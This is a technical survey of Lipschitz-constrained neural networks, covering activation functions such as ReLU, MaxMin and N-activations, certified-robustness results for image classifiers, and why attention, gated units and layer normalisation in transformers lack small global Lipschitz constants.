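Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 1 stays at 1, while 1/3 becomes 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and then 0.999 over five successive steps.

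Other methods build orthogonality into the formula for the weights. Brau and colleagues give the example of the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every square matrix θ, so training can adjust θ freely. For 2 × 2 matrices, this formula produces the rotations. A third approach changes the training algorithm so that every step keeps the weight matrix orthogonal.

Requiring orthogonal weights does not rule out the functions that need the full Lipschitz limit. Anil and colleagues consider a network with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and a gradient (the vector of its slopes with respect to each input) of length 1 almost everywhere. They prove that all the singular values of its matrices can be set to 1 without changing the function the network computes.

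### What ReLU loses when no layer can amplify

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x| and has a product bound of 2. Dividing both weight matrices by √2 lowers the bound to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2.

No other network with one hidden ReLU layer and a product bound of 1 can do better on both sides of zero. Let w contain the hidden neurons' input weights and u their output weights, both of length at most 1. Far to the right, only neurons with positive input weights are active, and far to the left, only those with negative ones. Write u₊, w₊, u₋ and w₋ for the corresponding parts of the two vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

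|slope on the right| + |slope on the left| ≤ ‖u₊‖·‖w₊‖ + ‖u₋‖·‖w₋‖ ≤ ‖u‖·‖w‖ ≤ 1

For |x|, this sum would have to be 2.

In the maximum norm, a ReLU network of any depth needs a product bound of at least 2 to represent |x|, even though |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Huster, Chiang and Chadha prove this in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) by adding up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope and of its slopes at the far left and far right. This total is at most 2k for a ReLU network with product bound k, and it is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. The sine also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope keeps changing, so no finite product bound is enough to approximate it closely along the whole line.

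Huster and colleagues add that the limit carries over to the Euclidean norm, but they wrongly assume that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its constant in the maximum norm. For example, a matrix with a single column (1, 1) has a spectral norm of √2 but a constant of 1 in the maximum norm.

Anil and colleagues prove the Euclidean case with a different argument. Training computes a network's gradient backwards through the layers, and no layer of a norm-constrained network can lengthen it. For the gradient to have length 1 at the end, every layer must preserve its length. A ReLU layer does so only if every neuron that affects the output is active, and a network where this holds for every input is linear. The theorem covers every activation function that acts on single numbers, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid cannot produce |x| under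 this constraint.

*Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) sharpens the result for ReLU. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces, and the paper proves that at most one piece can have a gradient of length 1. The network therefore cannot represent the hat function max(0, 1 − |x|), which has slope 1 from x = −1 to 0 and slope −1 from 0 to 1. The result also applies to leaky ReLU, and to every p-norm with p > 1.

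These theorems concern exact representation, but in the Euclidean norm a deep ReLU network can approximate |x| on a bounded interval with only two neurons per layer. The construction starts with the vector (x, 0), whose derivative is the same for positive and negative x. In each layer, one neuron removes a small component of the vector only when x is negative, while the other has a bias large enough to keep it always active. Each removal turns the derivative for negative x by an angle of π/N and multiplies its length by cos(π/N), which is close to 1 when N is large. After N layers, that derivative has reversed direction. The output has slope 1 for positive x and −(cos(π/N))ᴺ for negative x, which is about −0.61 with ten layers and −0.95 with a hundred.

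The obstacle is therefore combining ReLU with a norm limit on every layer. Neumayer and colleagues note that ReLU networks whose true Lipschitz constant is at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. But those networks may contain layers with norms above the limit, and their true constants are hard to compute.

Anil and colleagues also observed the conflict during training. When they trained ReLU networks with orthonormal weights on MNIST under a Lipschitz limit of 10, the steepest slopes they measured on the training data were closer to 8. In an unconstrained network, almost no neurons were active on more than 40% of the images. Under the tightest limits, about 10% of the neurons were active on every image and therefore acted linearly.

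### Sorting preserves what ReLU removes

MaxMin, which puts the larger of two pre-activations first, can produce |x| with a product bound of 1:

1. Multiply x by the weights (1, −1)/√2, which gives (x, −x)/√2.
2. Sort the pair, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. Take the weighted sum with weights (1, −1)/√2, which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1. MaxMin works here because it reorders each pair of numbers without discarding either. Its Jacobian is a permutation matrix wherever the two numbers differ, so it preserves the length of every small enough change. Large differences can still shrink; for example, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart, but MaxMin maps both to (1, 0).

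Anil and colleagues introduced GroupSort, which divides a layer's pre-activations into groups of a fixed size and sorts each group. MaxMin uses groups of two, and FullSort sorts the entire layer. MaxMin and FullSort can express the same functions, because a series of MaxMin layers can sort a whole list by swapping neighbours, and FullSort can sort pairs separately if the biases first move each pair into its own range of values. In practice, FullSort often needs fewer layers but is harder to train.

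Anil and colleagues measured how much of the Lipschitz limit a network can use by training networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two sets of data. This distance is the largest difference in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the sets, so a higher estimate is better. In one test, the best function was a cone with slope 1, and the correct distance was 1. With 512 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks reached 0.46, MaxMin networks 0.72 and FullSort networks 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU networks reached 0.49 and MaxMin networks 0.88.

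They then compared MNIST digits with images from a generator, using three-layer networks:

| Activation | Spectral normalisation | Orthonormal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |
| GroupSort, groups of four | 1.64 | 2.31 |

The weight constraint mattered about as much as the activation. Switching from ReLU to MaxMin raised the estimate by 43% with spectral normalisation and 54% with orthonormal weights. Switching from spectral normalisation to orthonormal weights raised it by 47% with ReLU and 59% with MaxMin.

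### The approximation theorem and its norm

Anil and colleagues prove that, for any p-norm, MaxMin networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired. The first weight matrix must not turn an input of p-norm 1 into an output with an entry larger than 1, and all later matrices must have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the maximum norm.

The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which requires two properties of the set of functions that the networks can compute:

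- For any two inputs and any two target values no further apart than the inputs, some function in the set takes those values. A single linear layer can do this.
- If the set contains f and g, it also contains their pointwise maximum and minimum. To build these, place the two networks side by side, sort their outputs and keep one of them.

Placing two networks side by side stacks their first weight matrices, and this step fails for the spectral norm. If both networks start with the weight row (1, 0), the stacked matrix has two identical rows. Its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is still 1, but its spectral norm is √2. A layer under the spectral-norm constraint therefore has to scale down each copy it makes of its input, which the maximum-norm constraint does not require.

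Certificates for Euclidean distance usually rely on the spectral norm, so the theorem does not cover the networks trained in most of this research. Anil and colleagues left the spectral-norm case open, though they had found no Lipschitz function that these networks failed to approximate in practice.

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found one with a single input. Their N-function has slope 1 up to x = −1/2, slope −1 from there to 1/2, and slope 1 again beyond. They prove that no MaxMin network with spectral norms of at most 1 can compute it on the whole line. Two absolute values in a row come close:

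| |x + ½| − 1 | − ½

This function equals the N-function for every x ≥ −3/2. Below −3/2, it rises as x decreases, while the N-function keeps falling. At x = −2, it gives 0 instead of −1. Prach and Lampert also trained MaxMin networks with three layers of 40 neurons to fit the N-function between −3 and 3, and concluded that even a good approximation seems impossible. Their proof covers only exact representation, so this conclusion rests on the experiment, which supports it only for networks of this kind.

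### Reflections, splines and the N-activation

MaxMin can be built from the absolute value and two rotations. Rotating a pair of numbers by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller number. Rotations have spectral norm 1, so networks with either activation can compute the same functions under a spectral-norm constraint.

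Householder activations generalise this idea. For a vector v of length 1, they return

z if vᵀz > 0, and z − 2(vᵀz)v otherwise

The second case reflects z across the plane perpendicular to v. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the two entries, so the activation is MaxMin. Training can choose other directions for v, but according to Prach and Lampert, MaxMin networks can already represent all the resulting functions.

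A learned spline does enlarge that set. It acts on one number at a time and consists of straight pieces whose end points and slopes the network learns, with every slope between -1 and 1. Neumayer and colleagues prove that three pieces are enough for a network to approximate anything that a norm-constrained network can compute with any other 1-Lipschitz activation acting on single numbers. This is because every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces can be built by composing functions with at most three pieces each.

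Under the spectral norm, spline networks can also represent every function that GroupSort networks can, because a spline can be the absolute value function. Neumayer and colleagues leave open whether spline networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of several inputs.

General splines are difficult to train. Prach and Lampert report that an earlier project needed three learning rates and additional loss terms to train them. Their own N-activation is a spline with fixed slopes (1, −1, 1) and two learned thresholds where the slope changes. With both thresholds at zero, it is the identity function. With the upper threshold at zero and the lower one far enough to the left, it equals the absolute value on any bounded range of inputs. They prove that networks using it can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable with finitely many straight pieces. A function with k kinks needs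 at most two neurons per layer and k + 5 linear layers. For image classification with certificates, they describe the N-activation as a competitive replacement for MaxMin, a more modest advantage than the theorem might suggest.

### The sine–cosine pair

Kuang and colleagues replace each pre-activation z with two outputs, cos z and sin z. Their slopes are −sin z and cos z, whose squares always add up to 1, so a small change in z moves the pair of outputs by the same distance wherever z is. No neuron saturates, unlike a single sine, which is flat at its peaks.

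The pair (cos z, sin z) moves around a circle as z grows, so two pre-activations that differ by 2π give the same outputs. A learned scale λ changes the outputs to λ·cos(z/λ) and λ·sin(z/λ). A larger λ enlarges the circle, so the outputs repeat only every 2πλ, and a small change in z still moves them by about the same distance. The pair also makes hidden biases unnecessary, because a shifted sine is a weighted sum of an unshifted sine and cosine. The weights then hold information that would otherwise be in the biases, which the product bound ignores.

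On MNIST, this design had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten Lipschitz limits. At a limit of 100, its loss was 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, the best of the competing designs with guaranteed bounds. At the three tightest limits, from 10 to 16.7, convex potential layers, a residual design that uses ReLU, had the lowest loss. Kuang and colleagues left MaxMin out of the classification test because it took too long to run. All the methods they tested had similar test accuracy.

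In another experiment, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The networks had to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned from the data. The sine–cosine networks' reconstruction error was 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. With 64 numbers per image, the error was 7.0 for sine–cosine, 9.3 for both MaxMin and the linear method, and 10.6 for ReLU (in thousandths of squared pixel brightness). MaxMin did little better than a linear map, although it preserves small changes as well as sine–cosine does, so preserving differences is not enough for good results. Both experiments used small networks and the same simple dataset.

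### ReLU in residual networks

The theorems against ReLU apply to networks that alternate between linear maps and activations. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, studies residual blocks of the form

x − τ·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

The Jacobian of such a block is I − τWᵀDW, where D is the diagonal matrix of ReLU's slopes. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. The block is therefore 1-Lipschitz, even though the general rule for residual blocks allows a constant of up to 3.

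A single block can compute |x|. With W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, it returns x + 2·ReLU(−x), which is x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones. The ReLU term maps all positive inputs to zero, but the skip connection preserves the differences between them. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and the same b and τ, the block computes MaxMin on a pair of numbers.

Murari and colleagues use this to prove that residual ReLU networks can approximate every scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm on a closed and bounded set. The theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not separately limit its first linear map, which makes these networks awkward to train. In another theorem, they add norm-constrained linear maps between the blocks. Every layer then has its own constraint, and the number of neurons per layer can stay fixed while the depth grows.

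A classifier outputs several scores, so it is not a scalar function. Murari and colleagues state an extension of their first theorem to functions with several outputs, but Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown. Neither theorem covers how large a network has to be or whether training will find suitable weights. Residual ReLU networks consist of blocks of the same form as convex potential layers, so the success of those layers at tight limits is some evidence that the networks also work in practice.

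### Certified accuracy in large networks

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. Their activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of a layer's entries and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 1/2, it can express the same functions as MaxMin. They kept the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with a step that shifts some of the entries one position up, down, left or right. The shift preserves lengths exactly because it only rearranges numbers.

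The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier designs. ImageNet is a far larger and more varied collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. The radii are Euclidean distances. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
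| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.141 | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.141 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
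| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

When both networks are the same size and use no artificial images, LipNeXt is only slightly ahead of BRONet on CIFAR-10. Most of its advantage comes from larger networks, which its simpler operations make practical to train.

The choice among length-preserving activations had little effect on certified robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter network reached 72.7% with MaxMin, 72.9% with β = 0.5, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with the absolute value applied to every entry. Artificial images raised the best of these results by six percentage points, about nine times the difference between the best and worst activation. Hu and colleagues did not include ReLU in this comparison.

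They train in low-precision arithmetic and approximate the steps that keep the matrices orthogonal, applying an exact correction once per epoch (a full pass through the training data). Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, not just the final calculation of the radius.

### Whether a Lipschitz limit must cost accuracy

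In principle, a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Huster and colleagues consider a finite set of examples from two classes, where any two examples with different labels are more than c apart. They construct a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c that classifies every example correctly and keeps the prediction fixed within a radius of c/2 of each example. The function is 1 at each example of one class and −1 at each example of the other, and it reaches 0 at a distance of c/2 from the nearest example.

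Real image datasets satisfy this condition by a wide margin. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away from the nearest image of another class. This would allow a radius of half that distance, 2.29, which is about 16 times the 0.141 in the table. Petersen and Zech give conditions on the training set under which a neural network can classify it correctly without adversarial examples.

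These statements cover known examples, but a useful classifier has to handle new ones. Huster and colleagues' function returns 0 for any image more than c/2 from every stored example, so they expect it to generalise poorly. Prach and Lampert cite two further reasons why robustness may be harder to learn than to construct. Fitting noisy training data robustly takes many times more parameters than data points. For some data, a simple robust classifier exists, but a classifier based on 1-Lipschitz scores has to learn a much more complicated function.

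Trained networks do lose accuracy, and they lose more when trained for larger radii. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt networks in the table differ mainly in the radius used in training. Raising it from 0.141 to 1 lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 57.0% to 41.0%. On CIFAR-10, an older network called AOL certified 49.0% of images at a radius of 0.424, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained without artificial images. But AOL classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

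Part of the loss seems to come from the networks and the amount of data rather than from the limit. In 2018, Huster and colleagues found that certificates were about as weak on training images as on new ones and that extra layers barely helped, and concluded that the networks were not expressive enough. Larger and better-designed networks have since eased that problem. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped only up to 64.

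On the much smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, networks are now short of training data. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without adding artificial images raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered certified robust accuracy at a radius of 0.424 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Adding artificial images raised the larger network's certified robust accuracy to 54.9%.

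With these images, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt classified 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to the 93.0% that Chiron and colleagues measured for an ordinary network with a different architecture, trained without the extra data. The remaining gap is in certified accuracy, and more data may close it only slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a later study by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 15% would take eight times as much data.

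A similar problem arises in networks without certificates. According to Brau and colleagues, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on 300 million artificial images and reached 74% accuracy under attack. Its developers estimated that this accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as they had used. Adversarial training places no fixed limit on the Lipschitz constant, so such limits alone cannot explain why robustness is so hard to achieve on this dataset.

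## Attention and gated units, which have no global constant

Most current language models are transformers. Two standard transformer components, attention and gated units, multiply parts of their input by one another. Such products can be arbitrarily steep, so neither component has a global Lipschitz constant.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. An attention layer lets every token draw on the others. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, scaled down by a fixed factor. Softmax turns token i's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the average of all the values under those weights. For tokens x₁ to xₙ,

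score(i, j) = xᵢᵀAxⱼ

output i = W_V·(Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ)

where A combines the query weights, the key weights and the scaling, W_V holds the value weights, and Pᵢ₁ to Pᵢₙ are the softmax of token i's scores.

### Two tokens are enough

Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, and all the weights are 1. The first token's scores are x₁² and x₁x₂, so its output is

p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂, with p = sigmoid(x₁(x₁ − x₂))

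The slope of this output with respect to x₁ is

p + p(1 − p)(x₁ − x₂)(2x₁ − x₂)

At x₁ = 0 we have p = 1/2, and the slope becomes

1/2 + x₂²/4

At x₁ = 0, the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is 25.5 when x₂ = 10 and 2,500.5 when x₂ = 100. It keeps growing with x₂, so no number bounds it for all inputs. With x₂ = 10, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 5 to about 7.3.

Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, which limits only how far the attention weights move for a given change in the scores. Near x₁ = 0, a change of h in x₁ changes the score x₁x₂ by h·x₂. The resulting shift in the weights is then multiplied by the difference between the two values, which is about x₂. Because each step contributes a factor of x₂, the output's sensitivity to x₁ grows as x₂².

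The second token, x₂, acts like the gain on a sigmoid. As x₂ increases, the steep region becomes steeper and narrower. With x₂ = 10, the slope is more than half its maximum only when x₁ is within about 0.18 of zero. With x₂ = 100, that distance is about 0.018.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For n one-number tokens of which one is zero, the zero token's output has slope 1/n + a·Var with respect to that token, where a is the product of the query and key weights and Var is the variance of the n tokens. The variance can be arbitrarily large, so the slope has no upper limit. Their proof extends to vectors and to every p-norm, and it still holds when biases are added to the queries and keys. The unbounded slope is stronger evidence than the explanation Luo and colleagues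 give, which is that the known upper bounds grow with the input, because those bounds may be loose.

### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Attention does have a finite constant if every token's vector has length at most R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give the Euclidean bound

√3·‖W_V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, shorten it to

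‖W_V‖·√n·(1 + 2R²‖A‖)

Both bounds grow with the square root of the number of tokens and, for large inputs, with the square of the input size. With 100 tokens, R = 10 and both norms equal to 1, the first bound is about 3,470 and the second 2,010. Neither bound is tight for every layer. In the two-token example with inputs between −10 and 10, the true constant is about 25.5, while the second bound is 284.

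The factor √n arises when all n tokens put their full weight on the same token. A change of length h in that token then appears in all n outputs, so the whole output moves by √n·h. Castin and colleagues prove that the worst case grows this fast up to a certain text length, and they estimate that the language models BERT and GPT-2 stay well below that length. Another bound doesn't depend on n, but it contains the factor e^(2‖A‖R²), which by their estimates would be at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, for the two models.

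The local constant of attention can grow more slowly with n on ordinary text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues fed passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset to BERT and to a GPT-2 with random weights, and computed the local constant of individual attention layers. It grew roughly as n^(1/4), which is a factor of 3.2 at 100 tokens, compared with 10 for √n. On inputs that they designed to be difficult, it grew as √n. In the trained GPT-2, however, growth could exceed √n even on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues suspect that its longer inputs also had larger token vectors, which would mean that R grew with n.

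*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) does not consider the limit R a serious restriction, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs in practice. This guarantees that the constant is finite, but it may still be large. Kim and colleagues add that each attention layer receives inputs from a different region, which depends on the weights of all earlier layers.

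### The attention weights affect the slope

The bounds above depend only on the sizes of the weights and inputs. Yudin and colleagues also bound the slope at a particular input, using the attention weights found there:

‖W_V‖·(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²·‖A‖·m)

Here X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens, and m is the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian over all tokens. If a token's largest attention weight is a and its second largest is b, the norm for that token is at most a(1 − a + b). This bound is 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, about 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.01 for equal weights on 100 tokens. Attention is therefore steepest when a token's weight is split evenly between two tokens, and much flatter when nearly all of it is on one token or it is spread evenly over many.

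On 5,000 photographs, this bound was tighter than the earlier ones in every attention layer of a large image transformer. Yudin and colleagues also added a training penalty that keeps m small. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the penalty raised accuracy from 13.1% to 18.9% under an attack that could shift every colour value by up to 4/255, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under a stronger search for adversarial examples, limited to shifts of 2/255, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%.

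### Gated units

Between their attention layers, many language models use SwiGLU, a unit that computes two weighted sums u and v of the same input and returns

SiLU(u)·v

A SwiGLU unit computes SiLU(u)·v, where u and v are two weighted sums of the inputs. Its slope with respect to v is SiLU(u), which grows without limit as u increases. If both sums equal z, the unit returns z²·sigmoid(z). The slope of that function is about 20 at z = 10 and 200 at z = 100, almost the same as for the squared ReLU.

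A gated unit still has no global Lipschitz constant if we replace SiLU with a gate that stays between 0 and 1. The unit sigmoid(u)·v has slope v/4 with respect to u at u = 0, and v can be arbitrarily large. SiLU on its own has a bounded slope because its gate and the number it multiplies depend on the same z. When z is large enough to amplify changes in the gate, the gate has already saturated. In a gated unit, u and v are separate sums, so v can be huge while u is 0, where the gate is steepest.

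As with attention, a limit on the input restores a bound. For a layer of SwiGLU units without biases, let W₁ and W₂ hold the weights for u and v, and let r₁ and r₂ be the lengths of their longest rows. Since SiLU's slope never exceeds 1.10 and its output is never larger in size than its input, the Jacobian's spectral norm at an input x is at most

‖x‖·(1.10·r₂‖W₁‖ + r₁‖W₂‖)

### What layer normalisation does

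Most transformers limit the size of these inputs with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. With a scale of 1 and no shift, a normalised token with 768 entries has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7, however large it was before. This limit gives the R used in the attention bounds.

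The division creates a steep region of its own. Take a token with entries t and −t. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is |t|, so the result is (1, −1) for every positive t and (−1, 1) for every negative t. Layer normalisation therefore jumps where a token's entries are all equal, just as the step function does at zero. Software usually avoids division by zero by adding a small number ε to the variance, which changes the first entry to

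t/√(t² + ε)

The slope at t = 0 is now 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. Kim and colleagues prove a bound in the maximum norm that is also proportional to 1/√ε.

Attention and SwiGLU therefore both have global constants when their input comes from layer normalisation with a positive ε, but the resulting bounds are very large. With 100 tokens of 768 entries, a scale of 1, and weight norms ‖A‖ and ‖W_V‖ of 1, the attention bound is 15,370. Multiplying by 316 gives about 4.9 million for a single layer.

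### Attention with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance between query and key. In the two-token example, the first token's weight on itself becomes sigmoid((x₁ − x₂)²), and the slope of its output is

p + 2(x₁ − x₂)²·p(1 − p)

This never exceeds about 1.30. When the tokens are far apart, the squared distance is large, but p(1 − p) is so small that the product is close to zero. The method works only if queries and keys share weights. Kim and colleagues prove that the constant is again infinite with separate weights. Even with shared weights, their bound grows with the text length n, as log n in the maximum norm and √n·log n in the Euclidean norm.

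They tested the design on predicting the next character of English text, with a fixed learning rate. Ordinary transformers failed to train beyond 10 layers, while those with distance-based attention trained stably at 18, the deepest tested. The best test losses were similar, 1.017 for dot products and 1.008 for distances. Dividing each attention layer by its bound makes the residual block invertible, but it raised the loss more. With two layers, the loss was 1.246, compared with 1.061 for the ordinary transformer, and the invertible model needed 16 layers to reach 1.029.

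Another fix scales every query and key to length 1, so the scores become cosines and cannot grow with the input. LipsFormer, a 2023 transformer design, does this. But dividing by a length causes the same problem near zero as layer normalisation. Nair tightens LipsFormer's attention bound with the correct softmax constant, but the tightened bound still contains the factors n² and 1/√ε. With n = 100 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁵ and all other factors equal to 1, the bound is about 3.3 million.

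*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds fully connected and attention layers as steps of gradient descent. The fully connected layers are 1-Lipschitz everywhere, but an attention layer is 1-Lipschitz only if its step is small enough for the region its inputs come from. The network is 1-Lipschitz in each token while the rest of the text stays fixed. It is also Lipschitz in the rest of the text, but with a constant that depends on the input region and need not be 1.

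### What a small bound costs a language model

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text while enforcing a Lipschitz bound throughout. They made several changes to a well-tuned public design:

- They removed layer normalisation and divided attention scores by the number of entries d instead of √d. Two perfectly aligned vectors with entries of typical size 1 have a dot product of d, so this keeps the scores at about 1 even in the worst case.
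- With N layers, each residual step became (N − 1)/N times the input plus 1/N times the block's output. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, so is this average.
- They replaced squared ReLU with GELU divided by 1.1289, and after every training step they reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen limit.

Their bounds apply to the largest root-mean-square norm of any token. The table also gives the largest single number that appeared inside each network on a batch of text (393,000 tokens for the first and last rows).

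| Network | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public design | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| LipsFormer | not enforced | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The constrained network that matched the public design also needed four times as much training text. Without any weight limit, the modified design failed to train.

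The bound explodes because the calculation multiplies slope bounds that can grow from layer to layer. It first bounds the size of the activations in each layer, much as for a chain of squared ReLUs, and then uses those bounds to limit the slopes. With a weight limit of 1, no activation vector can exceed norm 1, and attention's slope stays small. With a higher limit, the permitted activations grow with each layer, and so do the slope bounds for attention.

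In the last network, no activation in the test batch exceeded 160, far below the sizes that the calculation allows for. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the bound may be loose, and it very probably is. But small activations do not establish a small Lipschitz constant. A high-gain sigmoid, for example, has small outputs but a steep slope. The constant also depends on the worst input, and the batch contained ordinary text. Measuring slopes along directions chosen by an attacker would give a lower limit on the constant, but Newhouse and colleagues report attacks only on image classifiers.

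A language model with a true constant of 10 might still exceed 21.2% accuracy, because the training method excludes every network whose *bound* exceeds 10, including any whose true constant is far smaller. On a much easier task, predicting text by Shakespeare, a transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a public baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been carefully tuned.

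The looseness of the bound makes no difference for certification. A margin of 10 and a bound of 10²⁶⁴ give a certified radius of around 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to cover any input change that matters.

### Certificates for images and text

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stable training than for certificates.

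Text is harder to handle than images because a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Replacing a word swaps one token vector for another, which moves the input by √2 if the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The certified radius M/(√2·L) covers that distance only if the margin M exceeds 2L. A classifier of film reviews with L = 10 would need a margin above 20, or odds of about 485 million to one after softmax. Replacing a word with a synonym that has a similar vector requires a smaller margin, while replacing k unrelated words multiplies the required margin by √k.

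Inserting a word can change the input more than replacing one. A new word at the start of a 100-word review shifts every later word by one position, so almost every vector in the sequence changes. If neighbouring words have perpendicular vectors, the input moves a Euclidean distance of about 14, as far as if the entire review had been replaced, and the required margin rises to about 200.
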